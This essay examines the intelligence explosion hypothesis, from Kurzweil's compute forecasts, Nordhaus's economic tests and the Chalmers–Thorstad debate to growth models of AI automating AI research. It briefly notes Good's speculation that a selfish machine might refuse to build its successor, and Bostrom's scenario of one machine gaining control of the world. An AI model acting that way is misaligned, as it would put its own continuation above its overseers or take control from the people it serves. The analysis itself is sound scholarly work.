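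Prices kept falling, though more slowly than he expected. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar was improving by about 30 per cent a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The curve did not bend upwards, and nanotube circuits have not replaced silicon.

The slower rate weakens Kurzweil's claim that errors of several powers of ten in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move his dates by only a few years. A tenfold error moves the dates by about three years on his curve, but by nearly nine at 30 per cent growth a year. If growth continued at that rate from the advertised speed of the 2025 card, $1,000 would not buy the 10²⁶ calculations per second behind his 2045 date until about 2120. Machines that sped up chip research could bring this forward, but the forecast would then depend on the kind of feedback that an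 intelligence explosion requires.

Total compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year, largely because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. Companies continued to increase their spending in 2025 and 2026. Kurzweil's model allowed for rising expenditure, so this growth fits his forecast better. It also explains how AI could advance quickly even though the computing power available for $1,000 fell behind his schedule for matching a human brain. However, growth that relies on spending can continue only while investors are willing to fund it.

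### Allen and Greaves on complexity

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software half of the forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers can get this software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that any of these would succeed by 2045.

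They called their main reason the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) explains that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it becomes harder as they learn more. If so, the second of Kurzweil's equations is wrong, because the same amount of computing adds less and less knowledge. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly complained that the collection of biological data may grow exponentially, but insight grows only linearly.

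In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. One of these, which Kurzweil had repeated in 2006, is that the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the brain itself, because the genome contains that design and compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

That argument limits the length of the recipe, but a short recipe can be very hard to understand. Mathematicians have failed for decades to explain the behavior of some computer programs only a few lines long. The genome also works inside living cells, and the brain it builds learns from years of experience.

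AI development since 2011 has partly bypassed the dispute. Researchers still lack a detailed account of how the brain thinks, as Allen and Greaves expected, but developers built language models without one by training large networks on text. This approach is closest to the third route, building from scratch. Kurzweil had mentioned this possibility too, predicting in 2001 that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

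### Nordhaus's economic tests

If a singularity were approaching, it should eventually show up in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*. He estimated that the price of computing fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but argued that cheap computing does little for growth if production also needs things that remain scarce.

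The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above one, they can shift more and more work from people to computers, which then produce more computers, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually make no difference. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and improved information capital by 10 per cent a year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades, then exceeded the chart's range after about seventy years.

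In a draft with the same title, Nordhaus (2017) defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year and applied six tests to American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | About one, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
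| Capital's share of income rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly from 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Up, although the share of computers fell recently | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

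Two of the six tests were therefore positive, but only weakly. A commenter in the forum thread *link post are we approaching the singularity* counted seven tests in the paper, also with two positive. Later growth figures do not change this conclusion much. The American economy grew by between 2.5 and 3 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, far below 20 per cent.

These results are good evidence that no singularity was under way, but weaker evidence about when one might begin. The waits of a century come from extending past trends at a constant rate, as Kurzweil did, but with slower-moving data. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent only after capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent, so an economy could be on the path to a singularity for decades before growth rose much. The elasticity could also change if AI learned to do whole jobs. Nordhaus gave the example of aircraft,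 where output per pilot doubles when the crew falls from two to one but becomes unlimited when it falls from one to none.

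## Good's argument, Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's objections

Forty years before Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, I. J. Good published an argument that begins with a single machine better than people at designing machines. Kurzweil's dates depend on how fast computing gets cheaper, but Good's argument requires neither a price trend nor a date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, restated it as premises that a critic can accept or reject one at a time. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejected it because he thought the growth it requires very unlikely. The two philosophers disagree mainly about whether machines would keep making large improvements to their successors or whether the improvements would soon become too small to matter.

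### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

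People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso, as Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted the machine and expected it to explain how people could control it. But its makers could trust that explanation only if the machine was already well disposed towards them. The proviso concerns whether people could safely leave all later inventing to machines, not whether an explosion would happen.

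Good's inference skips some steps. Suppose M1 is the best machine people can design, and it is better than people at designing machines. Then M1 can design a machine, M2, that is better than any people can design, and therefore better than M1 itself. If greater intelligence always brings greater skill in design, M2 can design a still better M3, and so on.

Good's argument shows that each machine can be better than the last, but not by how much. If the gains shrink quickly enough, their total is limited, and Good gives no reason in the passage why they should stay large.

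Good also compared the machine with individual people, but large teams design computers. A machine that outperforms any single engineer might still do worse than ten thousand engineers working together. This problem is less serious, because the machine's owners could run many copies of it if they could afford the computers.

Good (1962) had already noted that a machine able to design a better one might decline to do so, because a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He guessed that it would arrive in 1978, but by 1965 he was more cautious and expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

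### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, and it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
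2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within centuries, give or take a century. Chalmers chose these long periods so that his case would not depend on forecasts like Vinge's and Kurzweil's. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over half. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to the date.

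Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and if people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people working deliberately should be able to produce it much faster. The second argument is weaker if evolution needed enormous luck. Only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to ask the question, so its success on Earth doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce.

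The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human thought depends on physical processes that no computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replied that engineers might build a machine that uses those processes, since the intelligence explosion argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that produced the work of a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

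The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because nobody knows how to improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is doubtful too, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. It might help indirectly if researchers ran the copies faster, altered them or used them to study how thinking works. Chalmers thought that hand-written programs, machine learning and artificial evolution were likely to be extendible. If one of these produced AI, researchers could improve the method and soon produce AI+.

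AI has since developed mainly through machine learning, and developers have repeatedly improved their systems with larger networks, more data and better training. That fits the premise well, although the step past human level could be harder than the steps before it. A network trained to imitate human writing might improve quickly until it matches its examples and slowly after that. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had no such limit, but many kinds of intellectual work have no test of success as clear as winning a game.

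### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supplied the step that Good had left out and called it the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second can be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, and by the same reasoning the third can be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the second. In general, if the first machine is δ times as intelligent as its makers, the nth machine is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as those original makers.

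With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. Chalmers also considered the possibility that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The combined gain, 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, never passes a factor of about 1.21. The table adds two cases in which the gains shrink more slowly.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations (start = 1) | Generations needed for a hundredfold gain | Highest level ever reached |
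|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 49 | No limit |
| Each gain 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8%…) | 2.49 | 65 | About 17,000 |
| Each gain a tenth smaller than the last (10%, 9%, 8.1%…) | 1.88 | Never | About 2.65 |
| Each gain half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | 1.21 | Never | About 1.21 |

Every machine in the table can design a better one, as Good said, but in two of the four cases the process ends with machines less than three times as intelligent as the people who started it. The argument therefore depends on the premise about returns.

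The table also shows that returns need not stay constant for ever. If each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, machines take sixteen more generations to become a hundred times as intelligent than they would with constant returns, and they eventually stop improving, but only at a level far above that. Chalmers similarly required the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

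Chalmers offered little evidence that it would hold for that long. He suggested that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next gain much larger than 10 per cent. As an example, he thought Alan Turing's ability to design machines was not vastly greater than an average person's, yet Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

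Thorstad made two objections to this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show what returns would be like after dozens of rounds of improvement. Second, intelligence is not the same as skill in design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Both objections are sound. The example makes it plausible that returns can be high at some point, but the thesis requires them to stay high.

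The phrase "10 per cent more intelligent" is also a problem. IQ scores rank people against one another and have no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 110 is not 10 per cent more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He asked for a scale that matches ordinary judgements about who is more intelligent, but people have no firm intuitions about ratios between minds far above their own. He also restated the argument using a particular ability, such as programming, instead of intelligence. Programming ability is easier to test, but proponents would then have to show that other important abilities improve with it.

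### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances and lack of motivation. The circumstances include wars, other disasters and resource shortages. As for motivation, people might decide not to build AI+, or governments might prevent it by law or force. Machines might also decline to create their successors, either by design or because they saw that doing so was against their interests, as in Good's example of a selfish machine.

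Chalmers thought lack of motivation was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop AI because, as Vinge had argued, doing so would make a rival more likely to get it first.

Chalmers accepted that one machine with a strong wish for more intelligent successors would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, but only if that machine came first. If it came later, other machines above the human level might already be able to restrain it.

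If gains shrink because better designs are too hard to find, the third premise is false, even if everyone wants an explosion and nothing interferes. Diminishing returns therefore do not count as a defeater. Chalmers admitted that resource shortages are harder to classify. A machine without enough chips could be described as lacking the ability to design a successor, or as having the ability but no opportunity. The choice affects whether a shortage would refute the premise or only delay the predicted explosion.

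### How much growth Thorstad's target requires

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond that of people. Even fast growth may fall short of what this claim requires. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years.

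This claim is stronger than the one Chalmers defended. Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades, and he suggested that superintelligence might mean a hundred times human intelligence. A hundredfold gain over twenty years requires growth of about 26 per cent a year, with no acceleration. Much of his conclusion could therefore be true even if there is no leap within months, but evidence that gains would stop early would count against both claims.

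Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so defenders must do more than show that an explosion is possible. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what evidence short of an actual explosion would satisfy Thorstad. If AI systems did more and more of the work of improving AI, for instance, and each round brought gains as large as the last, that would be evidence for the proportionality thesis long before any machine was a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

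The speed of growth also affects how much a single machine's goals would matter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that in a fast enough takeoff, one project would probably gain a large enough lead that its machine could control the world. If that machine pursued only one subject, the results would affect everyone. Thorstad points out that slower growth would give rivals time to compete and people time to respond. A machine with a single aim would then face others with different goals.

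### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's main evidence for diminishing returns comes from the history of research. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, drug companies obtained more than forty approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. In the 2000s they obtained fewer than one. Developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

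Computer chips followed the same pattern. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over that period only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad expects machines to run into the same difficulty. They may be better than people at keeping up with a large body of knowledge, but the remaining problems are hard whoever works on them.

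The strongest reply is that falling productivity slows progress only if research effort fails to keep up. Chips kept improving at roughly the same rate for four decades, despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity, because research effort grew. If AI systems can do the research, their owners can expand the effort by running more copies. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in 2023 that growth can become hyperbolic even when ideas get harder to find. Their result requires that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that the extra output can pay for more AI workers. Kremer proposed the same feedback for population, with people in place of AI workers.

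A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad presented diminishing returns as one of several reasons to demand a stronger argument than anyone has given, not as a decisive obstacle. The defender added that economic growth is a separate subject, on which most economists remain sceptical. The two predictions do differ, since an economy could grow tenfold in a decade without containing any mind that far surpasses people. But both depend on machines doing research that leads to more or better machines, so an answer about returns in one case bears on the other. The crucial quantity is how many times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

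### Bostrom and Moore's law

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the growth of machine intelligence with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that a system doubles in capacity every eighteen months while its designers' effort stays constant, which he said was roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves each time, and recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence.

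If the system does the design work itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence (I), its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², so growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad argues that Bostrom misread the history in two ways. First, design effort was not constant. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the beginning. Second, the intelligence of computers did not double each time the number of transistors did. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that Bostrom's own model, with the figures corrected, would not produce even exponential growth.

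The figures on research effort weaken the intelligence explosion argument less than they seem to, because the eighteen-fold rise is in the effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit. If chips doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The last doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000.

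Each doubling of hardware took about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before. If machines had done the research, and their capacity for it had doubled each time the hardware did, the effort available would have doubled while the effort needed rose by only 14 per cent. Each doubling would then have taken a little over half as long as the last, and growth would still have been hyperbolic.

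Thorstad's other correction is therefore the important one. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteen-fold. Self-improving machines would find each step harder without becoming much better at taking the next. Bostrom's conclusion depends on how much intelligence a given increase in hardware produces, which Moore's law does not describe.

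### How much intelligence more computing buys

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues that anyone who does must explain what "intelligent" means and why such an increase would bring extraordinary powers.

Thorstad relies on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If ability increases by one step with each doubling of computing power, a 33-million-fold increase adds about 25 steps. For ability to grow exponentially, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially.

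Thorstad also considers scaling laws, the formulas that relate a neural network's error rate to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. The error falls according to a power law, which on the leading estimates is too slow to meet Chalmers's condition of proportionate gains. Thorstad accepts that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but sees no reason to expect a series of such jumps to lead to superintelligence.

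The chess result depends on the rating scale. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in favour of the stronger player. Each 400-point gain multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so steady progress in rating points is exponential growth in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, a difficulty Chalmers had noticed with logarithmic scales. Thorstad's straight lines are good evidence against inferring intelligence directly from transistor counts, but they can't establish that intelligence grows slowly.

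Small gains can also have large effects. A trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can make a fortune, and a research system that rarely makes mistakes can complete long projects that a slightly less reliable one fails to finish. The explosion argument depends on how much better machines become at AI research, which ratings in chess or weather prediction measure only indirectly.

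### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process made of several parts can speed up only so far if one part stays slow. Suppose engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time, but not the rest. If they make those steps ten times faster, the whole program runs about five times faster. Even if those steps took no time at all, the program would run only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to AI self-improvement. Better AI may require new mines, factories and power stations, and if even one of these takes years to build, it can hold up everything else.

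One of Harris's commenters replied that the inputs to AI research can replace one another. If developers run short of data, they can look for methods that need less, or use more computing power to generate artificial data. If they run short of new methods, they can build larger systems with the old ones. Another commenter said the argument proves too much, because bottlenecks did not prevent machines from surpassing people at chess and Go.

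The argument about substitution is stronger than the one about games because it addresses Thorstad's assumption that a slow part stays necessary. Nordhaus's elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other. How far developers can replace chips with ideas also has to be measured, and neither side in the thread did so. The games are weaker evidence because chess programs took decades to surpass the best players, which is compatible with bottlenecks that slow progress without stopping it.

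Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. Packing more of them together produces heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects engineers to get round some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they do so and perhaps afterwards. He does not claim that the limits rule out superintelligence.

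Chalmers had accepted that physics sets limits but saw little reason to think people were close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently produced human intelligence and had already reached the maximum. One forum commenter went further and argued that people must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. On this view, human scientific ability is a side effect of skills that evolved for using tools and dealing with other people. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, which shows that human-level intelligence does not inherently need much power.

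The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a mathematical limit in his reply to Chalmers. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that for some problems, solutions are easy to check but no method finds them quickly in every case. Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that this was probably true but denied that it made an explosion less plausible. An intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who face the same mathematical limits.

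These replies show that intelligence above the human level is probably possible. They don't establish how fast machines could improve beyond that level, which is the part of the forecast that Thorstad doubts most.

### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, also replied to Chalmers. His *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If the computers running a simulated society and its world become twice as fast, everything in that world happens in half the time by an outside clock. The inhabitants notice no difference, because their own clocks have sped up too. They have the same thoughts and make the same discoveries in the same order, so nobody in the society has become more intelligent.

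If the minds speed up but nothing else does, however, they have extra time to think, like Vinge's prisoner, and can use it to make better decisions. Extra speed can therefore partly substitute for extra intelligence, but only when a mind is dealing with something slower than itself.

Chalmers also treated speed and intelligence as independent, and combined them in an example where each generation of machines takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. As in Solomonoff's model, the time between generations, measured by an outside clock, keeps halving, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

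To become a hundred times as intelligent, the machines need 49 generations, and the last would have to work about 280 trillion times as fast as the first. A much lower limit on speed would make little difference, however. If machines stopped getting faster after ten doublings, at about a thousand times the original speed, they would complete all 49 generations only about four weeks later than in the example. If their speed never increased, they would take 98 years.

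These figures hold only if designing a successor requires nothing except thought. If each generation also had to wait a month for experiments or training that faster thinking could not shorten, the 49 generations would take about eight years. If each had to wait a year for new chips, they would take more than fifty. Thorstad's bottlenecks therefore matter most when machines think quickly, because waiting then takes up nearly all the time.

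Chalmers also used speed as a fallback in case the proportionality thesis failed. Suppose that each gain is half the last, so that machines never become more than 1.21 times as intelligent as their human makers. If they also run a thousand times faster, each can do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Such a machine would be closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to a mind as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

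## A growth model of AI that improves AI

Whether Chalmers or Thorstad is right about self-improving machines depends on how much better AI gets for a given amount of research. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that describes this relationship for research in general.

The AI version usually covers only software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design or chip production. Better software can run on existing chips within days, while new chips need factories, so a sudden explosion would most likely start in software.

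### The equation and its threshold

Let A be software efficiency. If a new method trains an equally good system with half the computing power, A doubles. Let R be research effort. The equation is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when there is more of it. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve.

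Suppose first that people do the research and their effort doubles every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, at which the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. A then doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of effort, where r is the returns to research.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, provided that the compute needed to run AI systems falls as fast as the compute needed to train them. R therefore grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

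With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and all the doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. The table measures time in units of the first doubling.

| Doublings completed | Size of A (start = 1) | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.8 |
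|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 7.6 | 30 | 424 |

If the first doubling took six months, a millionfold gain would take 3.6 years with r = 1.2, ten years with r = 1 and about fifty years with r = 0.8.

These examples use a generous value of λ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ is at most 1, because adding researchers should not make each of them more productive. Under that assumption, r can exceed 1 only if β is below 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and all of them together take about fifteen times as long as the first. Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Phil Trammell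 argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026) that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from a period when people did the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Their best data, on image recognition, came from Epoch AI researchers and implied an r of about 1.4.

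Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted the estimate the same year in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. They raised it because the data counted savings in computing power but not improvements in what the systems could do. They lowered it because research computing had grown along with staff in the past but would stay fixed in a software explosion, and because ideas may run out as software nears its limits. They settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

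Within that range, progress could either slow down or speed up. With β = 1, an r of 0.4 makes the tenth doubling take about forty times as long as the first, while an r of 3.6 makes all the doublings together take only 1.2 times as long as the first. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years into one at about 20 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on adjustments they made largely by judgement.

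In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated r at 1 for language models. They used an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, and assumed that research effort also triples because staff numbers at the leading companies had grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Since 1 is the threshold, this estimate does little to show whether the true value is above or below it.

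Past software progress may also have depended on growing hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless training compute also grows. An estimate of r from years when hardware was growing would miss this limit.

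A reasonable reply is that researchers looked for methods that suited large training runs because the runs kept getting larger. With fixed hardware, they or the AI systems that replaced them would have reason to look for methods that made better use of small runs.

### When experiments run short

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might have nothing useful to do. How serious this is depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, for instance by identifying bad ideas before anyone tests them.

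Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus applied to capital and labour. Here, the elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase computing per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. The table shows how much a millionfold increase in researchers would raise total research effort if labour and experiments start with equal weight and the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

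| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | About 250,000 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In the first row, research at a given level of difficulty could never go more than twice as fast as before. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without help from AI.

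If the elasticity is exactly 1, explosive growth requires r to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. If that share is one half, r would have to exceed 2. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace experiments well enough that the original threshold of 1 applies.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. When they measured research computing in the ordinary way, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing. When they instead counted experiments as large as the training of a leading model, they got −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity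 of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

The two results differ because a unit of computing became cheaper while a full-sized experiment became more expensive. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Buyers usually spend a larger share on an input that gets cheaper when they can easily switch to it. But the leading models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive, they probably can't replace it.

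Allowing for the size of the leading models changed the estimate completely, which counts against the first version. If raw computing were the right measure, the estimate should not have changed. But the second version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version is meant to track the number of full-sized experiments, but this assumption makes that number constant.

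Epoch AI later estimated that the same company used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, but a change could distort both results. The staff figures are also rough, because they include operations and sales staff as well as researchers.

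Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but this overstates how well the first version held up. When they calculated the price of computing differently, that version's elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the crucial value of 1.

Full-sized experiments may also matter less if small ones predict their results. If researchers could learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. A fixed gain like this would not remove the bottleneck, but AI systems might remove it if they kept getting better at predicting large experiments from small ones.

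Company managers probably know more about this than anyone can learn from 27 observations. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He and eight co-authors call an acceleration in AI progress self-sustaining if it happens without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their basic model, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further software improvements. To measure the strength of a loop, they estimate the percentage by which each step's output rises when its input rises by 1%, then multiply these figures together.

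The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Among past models, those trained with ten times the compute scored about 15 points higher. If better software has the same effect as more compute, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

Suppose a one-point gain in the index makes research 15 per cent more productive. With r = 1, software efficiency eventually rises by about 15 per cent too, which adds about one more point, so the loop can sustain itself. At the time of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

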